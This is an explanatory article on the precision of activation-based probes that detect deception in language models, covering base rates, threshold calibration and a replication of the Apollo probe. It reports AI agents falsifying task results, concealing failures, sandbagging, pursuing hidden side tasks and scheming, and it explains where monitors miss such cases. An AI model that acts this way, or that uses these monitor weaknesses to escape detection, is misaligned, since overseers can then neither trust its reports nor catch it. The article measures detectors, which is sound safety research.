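# False alarms and precision in white-box detectors of AI deception

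## What the detectors read and how their errors are counted

A white-box deception detector is a classifier that reads a language model's internal state while the model processes text. It raises an alarm when that state resembles those associated with deception in the detector's training examples. Black-box methods use only the text. Researchers hope to use white-box detectors to audit models before release and to monitor AI agents as they work.

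Every white-box deception detector misses some deceptive responses and raises alarms on some honest ones. Anyone who receives an alarm needs to know the detector's precision, which is the probability that an alarm is correct. Precision depends on what the detector reads, the score at which it raises an alarm, and how rare deception is among the responses it checks.

### Activations, and why anyone reads them

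A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers; GPT-3 has 96. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the layers as communicating through a shared channel, the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream and adds the result of its computation, so a token's vector at any depth is the sum of its original vector and everything the earlier layers have added. Part of each layer, called attention, moves information from one token to another. The vector at the last word of an answer can therefore contain information from the question or from the system prompt (the instructions that precede a conversation). Each vector in the stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens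 of thousands in large ones. These vectors are called activations, and a simple detector takes them from a single layer.

The main reason to read them is that a lie and an honest answer can use the same words. In one part of Liars' Bench, a collection of lies and honest responses that Kretschmar and colleagues published in 2025, a model is asked whether it knows the answer to a hazardous question. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) picked out the 190 cases in which Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct replied exactly "I do not know the answer." The reply was a lie in 78 cases, where the model had shown that it did know, and honest in the other 112.

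Activations hold some of the missing information, but how much a detector can extract varies a good deal. A direction that Al Zami and colleagues built for this purpose outperformed more than 97.5% of random directions on those 190 replies, but by a modest margin. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) had far more success in *Telling FIBS* with two model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have a known fault. Both denied having the same hidden goal, but only one had it. The strongest probe, a small neural network that reads many layers and tokens at once, caught 94% of the lying denials while flagging 3% of the honest ones.

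Another attraction is that the simplest probe adds almost no computation, because the model computes its activations anyway. A second language model that checks the transcript has to process all of it. Such a checker can also read the model's written reasoning, where there is any, but Hollinsworth and colleagues consider this approach fragile because training can accidentally put pressure on the reasoning, and models can do more and more without writing it down.

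### Building a linear probe

The usual method goes back to *Representation Engineering* (Zou and colleagues, 2023), which placed the same statements after an instruction to be honest and after an instruction to be dishonest. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research turned that contrast into a supervised detector, the Apollo probe. Later studies commonly use it as a baseline, and *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes how to build it.

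The experimenter builds pairs of examples from two system prompts. One reads "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world", and the other says "a deceptive person" instead. After each prompt, the experimenter inserts the same factual sentence as though the model had written it, and discards the activations from the sentence's last five tokens. The remaining text might be "The blue whale is the", which could still continue with "largest" or "smallest". Both examples contain the same response, so any difference between their activations has to come from the instruction. Natarajan and colleagues used about 200 facts and recorded the residual stream at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, a small open-weight model from Google.

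Next comes the fitting. For an activation vector h, the probe computes a score

s = w·h + b

where w is a vector of weights as long as h, and b is a constant. The product w·h multiplies each number in h by its weight and adds up the results. Logistic regression, the standard way to choose w and b, converts the score into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). It then searches for the values that bring p close to 1 on activations from the deceptive prompt and close to 0 on those from the honest prompt. In practice it minimises the sum of −log p over the deceptive examples and −log(1 − p) over the honest ones, plus a penalty that keeps the weights small. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of activations and s measures how far h lies along it. A cruder method skips the fitting and takes w to be the average deceptive activation minus the average honest one.

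A response of T tokens yields T scores, and the Apollo probe averages them. Because the formula is linear, the average of the scores equals the score of the average activation, so scoring a whole response takes only one dot product. Averaging evens out stray high scores, but it also dilutes short lies. Suppose that ten tokens of a 200-token answer score +4 and the other 190 score −1. The average is −0.75, close to the −1 that an entirely honest answer would score. In *AgentDecept*, a benchmark of agents that run everyday errands in simulated apps, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) took the highest token score instead. This avoids the dilution, but a single odd token in a long honest transcript can set off a false alarm.

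Other probes read just one token. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) compares eight linear probes. Some read the last token of the response, and one reads the model's yes or no answer to a follow-up question, "Did you lie?", a method from *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026). Even descriptions of the Apollo probe differ. Natarajan and colleagues describe training it on every token left after the cut, while Cooney and colleagues trained their replication on only the last five of those tokens.

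Finally, the detector compares the averaged score with a threshold and raises an alarm if the score is higher. Developers often set the threshold so that 1% of answers to ordinary chat requests score above it.

This recipe's training data contain no lies that the model itself composed, only sentence openings that follow two different instructions. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes and found that the wording of the instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the choice of facts explained 2.5%. They conclude that the probe learns the intent to deceive, but these results are also consistent with the probe learning to recognise a kind of instruction. Von Klinski and colleagues point out that in some training sets the system prompt is the only difference between the honest and deceptive examples, so a probe that identifies the prompt would do well on them.

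Some detectors use features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead of raw activations. An SAE is a separate network that researchers train to represent each activation vector as a few active features out of many thousands, and to rebuild the vector from those few. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to something a person can name, such as French text, legal citations or deceit. A detector can then monitor the features that seem to concern deception, or feed the feature values into a classifier like the one above.

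### Lying, deceiving and being wrong

An alarm is false only relative to some idea of what the detector ought to catch, and the literature has more than one.

A model that gives a wrong answer in good faith is mistaken. *Representation Engineering* distinguishes a truthful model, which avoids false statements, from an honest one, which asserts what it believes, whether or not it is correct. A lie, or knowing falsehood, is a statement the model believes is false. Hollinsworth and colleagues note that a lie can therefore be true if the model's belief is mistaken.

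Researchers can't observe a model's beliefs directly, so in benchmarks they infer them from the model's answers elsewhere. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) gives the rule for one part of Liars' Bench, where a reply counts as a lie if the prompt told the model to deceive and the model then answered incorrectly about a statement it otherwise gets right. Requiring that the model otherwise gets the statement right excludes errors caused by ignorance.

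Strategic deception is a different target. Apollo Research's *Understanding strategic deception and deceptive alignment* (2023) defined it as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else in order to accomplish some outcome. This excludes a pathological liar whose incoherent lies serve no goal, and a model that flatters its users merely because flattery was common in its training data. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) emphasizes that a deceiver acts because of the effect on another's mind, as a bluffing poker player does but an opossum playing dead does not.

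Strategic deception also doesn't require a false statement. AgentDecept has useful examples, although its labels cover what an agent reported, not its intent. In one task, an agent had to forward a return label to the user's friend, but the attachment was unreadable. One agent told the user so, which the benchmark treats as honest failure. Another created a text file, gave it the label's filename, emailed it and reported that it had sent the printable label. Zhang and colleagues call this kind of explicit false claim falsification. They also count concealment, where the agent omits a material fact it knew from a report that implies completeness, and equivocation, where it describes a known problem evasively. An agent can do either without making a false statement.

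The error counts depend on what the detector is meant to detect. If a probe fires on an evasive but accurate report, that is a false alarm for a lie detector and a true positive for a deception detector. The detector in *Representation Engineering* responded to hallucinations as well as to deliberate falsehoods. Zou and colleagues reported this as a capability, but an auditor looking only for lies would have to count every alarm on a hallucination as false. A probe's name doesn't reliably show its target either, since von Klinski and colleagues observe that some "deception probes" are in effect trained to detect lies.

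### Counting the errors

Suppose that the target is settled and a detector checks 1,000 responses, of which 100 are deceptive. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Deceptive | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 80 | 18 | 98 |
| No alarm | 20 | 882 | 902 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The measures that papers report at a fixed threshold all come from these cells.

| Measure | Definition | Value here |
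|---|---|---|
| True positive rate (TPR), or recall | Share of deceptive cases that raise an alarm | 80/100 = 80% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | Share of honest cases that raise an alarm | 18/900 = 2% |
| Precision | Share of alarms that are true | 80/98 = 82% |
| Base rate | Share of all cases that are deceptive | 100/1,000 = 10% |
| Balanced accuracy | Average of the TPR and the true negative rate (the share of honest cases that raise no alarm) | (80% + 98%)/2 = 0.89 |
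| Likelihood ratio | TPR divided by FPR | 80%/2% = 40 |

People easily confuse the false positive rate with the share of alarms that are false. The false positive rate is the 18 false alarms divided by the 900 honest responses, or 2%. The share of alarms that are false is the same 18 divided by all 98 alarms, or 18%. Only this share depends on the base rate, and it grows as deception becomes rarer.

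AUROC, probably the most common headline figure, needs no threshold. It is the share of all pairs of one deceptive and one honest response in which the deceptive response has the higher score. The 100 deceptive and 900 honest responses in the example make 90,000 such pairs. An AUROC of 1 means perfect ranking, 0.5 means guessing, and anything lower means that the detector tends to rank honest responses above deceptive ones. Al Zami and colleagues trained a probe on instruction pairs and tested it on the hazardous-knowledge questions described above. It reached an AUROC of 0.936 at layer 40 of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, but the same method gave only 0.109 at layer 20.

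A high AUROC does not determine the error rates at any particular threshold. One detector might score 45 of the 900 honest responses above all 100 deceptive ones and the other 855 below them. It ranks 100 × 855 of the 90,000 pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.95. Another might score 95 of the deceptive responses above every honest one and the other five below them all. It ranks 95 × 900 pairs correctly, which also gives 0.95. If the developers can tolerate false alarms on at most 1% of honest responses, the first detector catches no deception and the second catches 95% of it. Adding a constant to every score would also leave AUROC unchanged, but it could move any number of responses across a fixed threshold.

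The probe with the AUROC of 0.936 flagged none of the 139 lies at the benchmark's threshold, which 1% of answers to ordinary instructions exceed. Al Zami and colleagues also tried cutoffs that flag 1% of each dataset's own honest answers. At those cutoffs, one of their detectors, with an average AUROC of 0.899, caught 47% of the lies, while another, with 0.906, caught 38%. The two averages are too close to rank the detectors with confidence, and they don't reflect the gap in recall.

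Balanced accuracy does depend on the threshold, and it exposes some of these failures. When Cooney and colleagues tested the Apollo probe on their model organisms, its median AUROC was 0.75, so it ranked lies above honest answers more often than not. But its median balanced accuracy at its threshold was only 0.52, barely above the 0.5 that a detector that never fires would score. Balanced accuracy also gives both kinds of error equal weight, which suits few people who have to act on alarms. The detector in the table has a balanced accuracy of 0.89. A detector with a recall of 98% and a false positive rate of 20% would score the same, but on the same 1,000 responses it would raise 98 true alarms and 180 false ones. Its precision would be 35%, compared with 82% for the detector in the table.

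## Why a low false positive rate can still mean that most alarms are false

The detector had 82% precision when one in ten of the responses it checked was deceptive. If only one in 10,000 were deceptive, almost all of its alarms would be false, even with the same error rates. There would be so many honest responses that false alarms on even a small share of them would far outnumber the correct alarms.

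### From error rates to precision

Suppose that a detector checks N responses, and let b be the base rate. Then N·b responses are deceptive, and the detector raises an alarm on a fraction TPR of them. The other N·(1 − b) are honest, and it raises an alarm on a fraction FPR of those. Dividing the true alarms by all the alarms gives the precision, and N cancels:

precision = TPR·b / (TPR·b + FPR·(1 − b))

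This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, with the alarm as the evidence.

A better detector might have a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%. If it runs on a million responses, of which 100 are deceptive, it catches 95 of the deceptive ones. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 honest responses, which is 9,999 false alarms. Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are true, so the precision is about 0.9%. The next table varies only the base rate.

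| Base rate | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 475,000 | 5,000 | 99% |
| 1 in 10 | 95,000 | 9,000 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9.5 | 10,000 | 0.1% |

Once deception is rare, further drops in the base rate reduce true alarms proportionally but barely change the number of false alarms. Better recall helps little. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000 and a false positive rate of 1%, a detector that caught all 100 deceptive responses in a million would still have a precision of only 1%. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% instead would raise precision to 8.7%.

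### How strong the evidence is

It doesn't follow that the alarm is worthless. The calculation is easier to interpret in odds, which compare the chance that a response is deceptive with the chance that it is honest. Before the alarm, the odds were 100 to 999,900, or 1 to 9,999. Among the flagged responses they are 95 to 9,999, or about 1 to 105. The alarm multiplied the odds by 95, which is the likelihood ratio:

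odds after the alarm = odds before the alarm × TPR/FPR

The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence independently of the base rate. A factor of 95 is strong evidence, but with starting odds of 1 to 9,999, the flagged response is still probably honest. With this detector, an alarm is more likely true than false only if more than one response in 96 is deceptive. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the false positive rate would have to fall to just below 0.01% for an alarm to be more likely true than false.

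A response that the detector does not flag is very unlikely to be deceptive. Of the million responses, 989,906 are unflagged, and only five of those are deceptive, about one in 198,000. The roughly 10,000 flagged responses contain nearly all the deception, so the detector is useful to someone who can search through them. But a flag on any one response is weak grounds for accusing the model of deception.

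### Intrusion detectors and polygraphs

The same arithmetic applies to intrusion detection systems, which scan records of activity on a computer network for signs of a break-in. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor in such a system's performance, contrary to what people in the field had thought.

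The journal version, Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), describes an imaginary site with a couple of dozen users whose machines write a million log records a day. It assumes two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, so the base rate is 2 in 100,000. Even if the system catches every intrusion, it needs a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be true. Lowering recall to 70% reduces precision only to 58%, but raising the false positive rate to 1 in 1,000 reduces it to about 2%, even with perfect recall. Axelsson conceded that real figures for attempted intrusions were hard to get. The base rate also seemed likely to fall, because faster computers would write more log records and attacks were unlikely to increase as quickly.

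The US National Research Council did a similar calculation for people in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), which considered whether government agencies should use polygraphs to screen staff at sensitive sites such as the Department of Energy's laboratories. The Council imagined 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, and a polygraph with an accuracy index (the same quantity as AUROC) of 0.90, which it did not expect real polygraphs to reach. It did the calculation for two thresholds. The last column shows the precision, calculated from the Council's counts.

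| Threshold | Spies who fail the test | Innocent employees who fail | Spies who pass | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set to catch about 80% of spies | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | 0.5% |
| Set to limit false alarms | 2 | 39 | 8 | 4.9% |

The stricter threshold makes each alarm about ten times as likely to be true, but it misses eight of the ten spies. Although it classifies more than 99.5% of the employees correctly, a polygraph that passed everybody would classify 99.9% correctly, because that share of them is innocent.

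The National Research Council then compared screening with criminal investigation, using a test with an accuracy index of 0.80 and a threshold that catches half of the deceivers. If police give the test only to suspects, half of whom are guilty, 81% of the people who fail are deceptive. If an agency gives it to a workforce in which one person in 1,000 is deceptive, 0.4% of the people who fail are deceptive. The Council warned against taking the exact numbers literally, because they rest on a simple model of how scores are distributed, but it expected the orders of magnitude to hold.

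It also concluded that the base rate matters far more than the accuracy of the test or the choice of threshold. That may seem to conflict with Axelsson's emphasis on the false alarm rate, but both follow from one expression:

false alarms per true alarm = (FPR/TPR) × (1 − b)/b

Axelsson held b fixed and asked what a detector's designer could improve. The Council compared different uses of one test, and b can vary by a factor of hundreds between those uses.

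### Why balanced tests hide the problem

A benchmark with equal numbers of lies and honest answers resembles the police station where half of the suspects are guilty. On such a benchmark, the detector with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate would have a precision of 99% and an accuracy of 97%. Neither figure predicts what share of its alarms would be correct on ordinary traffic. Accuracy can even be higher for a detector that catches no lies. On the million responses with 100 deceptive ones, this detector's accuracy is 99.0%, compared with 99.99% for a detector that never raises an alarm.

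Researchers have good reasons for balancing their data. Models rarely deceive spontaneously, as Hollinsworth and colleagues note, so experimenters have to provoke lies with games, instructions or pressure. If only 1 in 10,000 responses were naturally deceptive, they would need to label about a million to collect 100 lies. Balancing the data doesn't distort the true and false positive rates, but it does make precision higher than it would be at the natural rate of deception.

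Hollinsworth and colleagues tested probes on BashArena, a set of tasks in which an AI agent works with tools and, in some runs, is also told to pursue a hidden side task. In one comparison, 46% of the steps they scored came from runs in which the agent had already begun the side task. Their probe flagged 73% of those steps at a false positive rate of 1%, so about 98% of its alarms were true. If only one step in 10,000 were of this kind, fewer than 1% of the alarms would be true at the same error rates.

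A detector can also score perfectly on a few hundred honest examples and still have very poor precision in deployment. If it raises no false alarms on 500 honest answers, we can only rule out false positive rates above roughly 0.6%, with 95% confidence. At a rate of 0.6%, it would raise about 6,000 false alarms per million responses. If it caught 95 lies in those million responses, there would be about 63 false alarms for every true one.

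Some monitors of AI agents have modest precision even in tests. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) reports that between 39.4% and 57.9% of the alarms from mainstream safety monitors were on safe runs. These figures are the share of alarms that are false, although the paper calls this a high false-positive rate. If the monitors kept the same error rates in traffic with fewer unsafe runs, a larger share of their alarms would be false.

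### Long tasks give a detector many chances to be wrong

So far each response has received one score. A detector that monitors an agent often scores every step, such as a tool command and its result. If the false positive rate is 1% per step and the errors are independent, an honest task of n steps raises no alarm with probability 0.99ⁿ. For 40 steps that is 67%, so the chance of at least one false alarm is 33%.

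A run of 40 steps is not unusually long. In Hollinsworth and colleagues' BashArena data, runs averaged about 40 steps for Kimi K3 and about 94 for Nemotron-3 Ultra. At 94 steps, an honest task would have a 61% chance of triggering a false alarm.

True alarms don't accumulate to the same extent, because recall was already high. If a deceptive task of 40 steps contains one deceptive step, which the detector catches 95% of the time, the detector flags the task 97% of the time, including accidental alarms on the other 39 steps. It also flags 33% of honest tasks, so the likelihood ratio for a whole task is 97% divided by 33%, or about 3, compared with 95 for a single step. If one task in 100 is deceptive, an alarm somewhere in a task raises the probability that the task is deceptive from 1% to only about 3%.

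The errors are probably not independent, though. Neighbouring steps share most of their context, so whatever set off the probe at one step is often still there at the next. Clustering doesn't change the average of 0.4 false alarms per honest 40-step task, but it concentrates them in fewer tasks. If false alarms came in bursts of four, only about 10% of honest tasks would have any. In the extreme case, where a task sets off the alarm at every step or at none, only 1% would.

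Clustering therefore keeps many honest tasks free of false alarms, but it also makes repeated alarms less informative. Four alarms in a row would multiply the odds by 95 four times only if the errors were independent. If the errors share a cause, the last three alarms may add almost no evidence to the first. The false positive rate per step doesn't determine how many honest tasks will trigger an alarm, so developers have to count those tasks directly.

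The same issue arises for monitors that read text. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (*The Answer Is Not the Argument*, 2026) asked language models to find errors in written solutions to physics problems. In one condition, the monitor judged one step at a time, and the whole solution counted as wrong if the monitor flagged any step. They reported this condition separately from the others, partly because its false positive rate grows with the length of the solution.

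### How often deployed models deceive

Everything above depends on the base rate, and there is no single figure to use. Some of the most detailed public numbers come from OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026), which examined about 700,000 ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.4 from two weeks in March 2026. An AI grader with access to the model's reasoning checked the final response in each conversation for several kinds of misbehaviour. The last column below shows the precision that a detector with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate would have if it targeted each behaviour alone.

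| Behaviour | Rate per 100,000 responses | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Presenting information as true when the model's reasoning indicates otherwise | 322.3 | 23% |
| Claiming to have completed a task or answered a question without doing so | 259.1 | 20% |
| Misstating a tool's output or inventing a result | 206.8 | 16% |
| Claiming to be working in the background | 8.3 | 0.8% |

The first row is close to a knowing falsehood. The second may include honest mistakes about whether the work was finished. Williams and colleagues also counted 246.8 responses per 100,000 that presented uncertain information as certain. These might qualify as deception without being lies. A broad definition of deception could include all five of these behaviours, plus claims of first-hand experience of the physical world and cases where the model used its browser as a calculator but behaved as though it had searched.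 Together these make up at most 1.1% of responses, and less if some responses fall into more than one category. Even at 1.1%, the detector's precision would be only about 52%.

These rates also change from one model to the next. Misstated or invented tool results rose from 65.0 per 100,000 with GPT-5.2 to 206.8 with GPT-5.4. If a detector's error rates had stayed the same, its precision on that behaviour would have risen from 6% to 16%. False claims of background work roughly halved over the same period, which would have lowered precision for that behaviour.

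The measured rates are themselves subject to false positives. If the grader wrongly labelled one honest response in 1,000, it would add about 100 cases per 100,000, nearly half of the reported rate for tool results. Williams and colleagues validated their graders but acknowledge that these may be imperfect. They also point out that spotting deceptive or strategic behaviour often depends on the model revealing its intent in its reasoning, so the count could miss a model that hid its intent. Their sample leaves out business accounts, coding agents and software that calls the model directly, where the rates may be quite different.

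The base rate can be much higher in other settings. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) gave models persuasion and negotiation tasks without telling them to deceive. The two most deceptive, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and gpt-4o-mini, averaged 0.46 on a measure of deception called belief misalignment. This is a score rather than a frequency, so it can't be substituted for b in the formula, but it suggests that a detector watching a sales or negotiation agent would face a much higher base rate than one watching general chat.

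The available evidence suggests that coherent scheming is very rare. IT Brief UK reported that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of runs by its internal coding agents over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered alerts of moderate severity, and many of these conversations were deliberate tests by staff. No real conversation triggered the highest level of alert, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming.

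If the monitor catches every case of scheming, finding none in ten million runs would put the rate below about 3 in 10 million, with 95% confidence. At that rate, a detector with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate would raise about 35,000 false alarms for each true one. But the bound depends on the monitor's recall on real scheming, which nobody can measure without real cases. If the monitor catches only one case in ten, the true rate could be ten times as high.

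The National Research Council noted that base rates are never known in employee screening and that they depend on the offence. Careless disclosure of classified information, including "pillow talk", is probably far more common than espionage. A detector of AI deception may likewise have fairly high precision for invented tool results but very low precision for scheming, even if its error rates are the same for both.

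## How the alarm threshold is set and how a stated 1% can be wrong

The calculations so far have taken the false positive rate as given, but in practice developers choose it. They decide what share of honest responses they are willing to flag, then set the threshold at the score that only that share exceeds. A stated rate of 1% usually means that 1% of one particular collection of honest responses scored above the threshold. The rate on other honest responses may be quite different, and developers can also misplace the threshold.

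### Calibrating on ordinary answers

Developers usually calibrate the threshold on answers to everyday requests. Cooney and colleagues used answers from Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions. The probe scores each answer, and the developer sets the threshold at the 99th percentile of the scores. With 1,000 answers, the threshold falls between the tenth and eleventh highest scores.

The developer has to score the calibration answers the same way as later responses. One of Cooney and colleagues' probes reads the model's reply to "Did you lie?", so they added that question to the Alpaca answers too. They trained and calibrated each probe separately for each model, because a score of 2 from one probe may not mean the same as a 2 from another.

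This procedure is popular partly because it doesn't require collecting or labeling lies. The developer only has to assume that answers to ordinary requests are honest. But because calibration uses no lies, it sets only the false positive rate, and the recall is whatever the resulting threshold gives.

A developer who has good examples of what the probe should detect can instead set the threshold to catch a chosen share of them, then measure the false positive rate. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) did this with probes for harmful prompts, placing the threshold so that about 95% of 595 harmful examples scored above it. Calibrating a deception probe this way would require lies that resemble the ones it will face, which are much harder to get than harmful prompts.

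Some researchers don't calibrate the threshold at all. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) used a common default, raising an alarm whenever the probe's probability of deception exceeded 0.5. In one test, a model was instructed to convince a user of something false about itself. A probe that read a follow-up question caught essentially all of the lies, but its AUROC was only 0.54. It must also have flagged at least about 46% of the honest responses. Any honest response below the threshold ranks below essentially every lie, so if more than about 54% of the honest responses had been below it, the AUROC would have been higher than 0.54.

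### The Apollo probe's headline result

Much of the Apollo probe's reputation comes from two results that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in 2025 for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Its AUROCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. With a threshold meant to flag 1% of chat answers unrelated to deception, the probe flagged 95% to 99% of deceptive responses. Later papers report these figures slightly differently. Natarajan and colleagues cite AUROCs above 0.96 on tasks such as insider trading and sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on an evaluation. Cooney and colleagues cite a recall of at least 96% at a false positive rate of 1%.

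The recall figure comes from deceptive responses in scenarios such as insider trading, while the 1% false positive rate comes from ordinary chat. So even if both figures are accurate, they don't show how often the probe flags an honest response in an insider-trading scenario.

The 1% figure is also doubtful. In June 2026, Cooney and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute published an attempt to replicate the probe. They could reproduce the reported performance only by following the code released by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at a point where it appears to differ from the described method.

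According to the description, the developer averages the token scores within each calibration answer and sets the threshold at the value that 1% of those averages exceed. The released code instead pooled the tokens from all the answers and took the 99th percentile of their scores. The detector then compared each response's average score with this token-level threshold. When Cooney and colleagues corrected the calibration, recall (the share of deceptive responses the probe caught) fell from 96% to 73.2% on a set of role-playing dialogues.

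The correction doesn't change the AUROCs, because they don't depend on a threshold. Cooney and colleagues give a corrected recall only for the role-playing set, so the size of the effect on the other sets is unclear.

### Why pooling tokens changes the threshold

The drop in recall is a little surprising. Individual token scores vary more than averages do, so the top 1% of tokens should start at a higher score than the top 1% of averages. If so, the released code would have set the threshold too high, and correcting it would have raised recall.

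Answer length can reverse this. A 200-token answer counts 50 times as much as a four-token answer in the pooled calculation, but the two count equally when each answer is reduced to one average. Two invented calibration sets of 1,000 honest answers show the effect. In both, ordinary tokens have scores spread evenly between −3 and −1.

| Calibration set | Pooled threshold | Per-response threshold | Honest answers above the pooled threshold |
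|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 answers of 100 tokens, each with two stray tokens that score +3 | +3 | about −1.8 | 0% |
| 950 answers of 200 ordinary tokens, and 50 replies of four tokens with averages spread from +1 to +3 | about −1 | about +2.6 | 5% |

In the first set, stray tokens make up 2% of all tokens, so they determine the pooled threshold. They barely affect the averages, which are all close to −1.9. The pooled threshold is so high that no honest answer reaches it, but a deceptive response that averages +1 would also go undetected.

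In the second set, the short replies are 5% of the answers but only about 0.1% of the tokens, so they have almost no effect on the pooled threshold, which is about −1. All 50 short replies score above it, so a detector with a nominal false positive rate of 1% flags 5% of honest answers. It also catches the deceptive response that averages +1, which it would miss at the correct threshold of +2.6.

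The Apollo probe's fall in recall matches the direction of the second example. Short replies are a plausible cause, and a few answers with extremely high token scores could have a similar effect, but Cooney and colleagues don't identify a cause.

### What the original false positive rate probably was

The headline recall of 96% probably came with a false positive rate above the stated 1%, even on the ordinary chat used for calibration. Cooney and colleagues don't report how many benign answers exceeded the original threshold, but recall was lower with the corrected one. If the probe and the deceptive responses stayed the same, recall could fall only because the threshold rose. Since 1% of calibration answers exceed the corrected threshold, more than 1% must have exceeded the lower, original one.

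We can't tell from the recall alone how far above 1% the original false positive rate was, because that depends on how many benign answers scored between the two thresholds. The size of the excess matters a good deal for precision. Suppose one response in 1,000 is deceptive. A detector with the advertised 96% recall and 1% false positive rate would have a precision of 8.8%. With the corrected recall of 73.2% and a true 1% false positive rate, precision would be 6.8%. But if the original threshold flagged 5% of honest answers, as in the invented example, its precision would have been only 1.9%.

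The corrected probe may therefore be the better source of alarms, even though it catches fewer lies. An auditor relying on the original figures would have expected about ten false alarms for each true one, but could have received many more even if the traffic had not changed.

### Recall can swing when AUROC barely moves

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had themselves warned that the choice of threshold was highly unstable. According to Cooney and colleagues' account of this warning, small changes such as reading a different layer produced large variations in recall.

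Layer choice seems to matter less in studies of AUROC. In Natarajan and colleagues' comparison of 2,000 probes, the choice among three layers explained 2.7% of the variation in AUROC on Gemma 2 9B. When they repeated the analysis on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, layer choice explained 5.8%. This is compatible with the warning, because AUROC can stay the same while recall at a given threshold changes.

For example, Moustafa and colleagues trained a probe that includes interactions between pairs of activations in Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, once about a fifth of the way through the model and once about two thirds of the way through. When the task was to convince a user of something false, the AUROC was 0.66 at the first depth and 0.67 at the second, but recall fell from 91% to 76%. On multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects, another of their probes had higher recall at the greater depth (66%,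 up from 39%), while its AUROC halved from 0.64 to 0.32. These depths are far apart and the threshold was the uncalibrated 0.5, so the results don't show how much recall would change between neighbouring layers after calibration.

The wording of a follow-up question can also matter. Cooney and colleagues built and recalibrated their follow-up probe three times, changing only the question. Across models, the median balanced accuracy was 0.82 for "did you lie" and 0.79 for each of the other two questions, which asked about honesty and truthfulness. But on DeepSeek-V3.2, it fell from 0.87 to 0.73 when the question asked whether the model was being honest. If the false positive rate stayed at 1%, recall would have fallen from 75% to 47%. On Gemma 2 9B, asking whether the answer was truthful raised balanced accuracy from 0.70 to 0.79, so no wording was best for every model.

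The AgentDecept benchmark shows that a small change in one error rate can come with a large change in the other. Zhang and colleagues tested a probe for explicit false claims on 37 deceptive runs by Gemini models and 295 other runs, and it had an AUROC of 0.979.

| Target false positive rate | Deceptive runs caught | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7 of 37 | 18.9% |
| 2% | 21 of 37 | 56.8% |
| 5% | 37 of 37 | 100% |

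A developer who aimed for a 1% false positive rate but accidentally got 2% would report three times the recall. With only 37 deceptive runs, all three figures are rough, but a jump from seven detected runs to 21 is hard to explain by chance when the same runs are scored at both thresholds. Zhang and colleagues also set the false positive rate per turn but measured recall per run, so the probe could flag a larger share of honest runs than the target rate.

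A monitor with a high AUROC can also miss every case at its chosen threshold. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) tested monitors on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which text planted in a tool's output is meant to hijack an AI agent. One monitor had an AUROC of 0.922 for predicting whether the agent would obey the planted text. At a threshold set in advance for a 5% false alarm rate, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed. Hijacking isn't deception, but the monitor was a probe on activations and the threshold problem is the same.

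### Thresholds chosen on the test data

Researchers can avoid some of these surprises by choosing the threshold after seeing the test scores, so that exactly 1% of the honest test responses exceed it. The false positive rate on the test set is then 1% by construction, so it provides no evidence about the rate on new responses.

This can still be a fair way to compare two probes, but it is less informative about deployment. When Hollinsworth and colleagues tested whether a probe could tell a lying denial of a hidden goal from an honest one, they used "in-distribution" thresholds, set on data of the same kind as the test data. Someone auditing a new model would not normally have denials already known to be honest. They would have to use a threshold set on other data, which could change both error rates.

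Medical researchers have measured how much choosing a cutoff on the test data can make a test look more accurate than it is. *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* drew samples from a large collection of patient data and picked the cutoff that worked best in each. This overstated recall by an average of 6.4 percentage points in samples of 100 people, 2.2 points in samples of 500, and 1.8 points in samples of 1,000. The estimated share of healthy people whom the questionnaire correctly cleared stayed within about one point of the true value.

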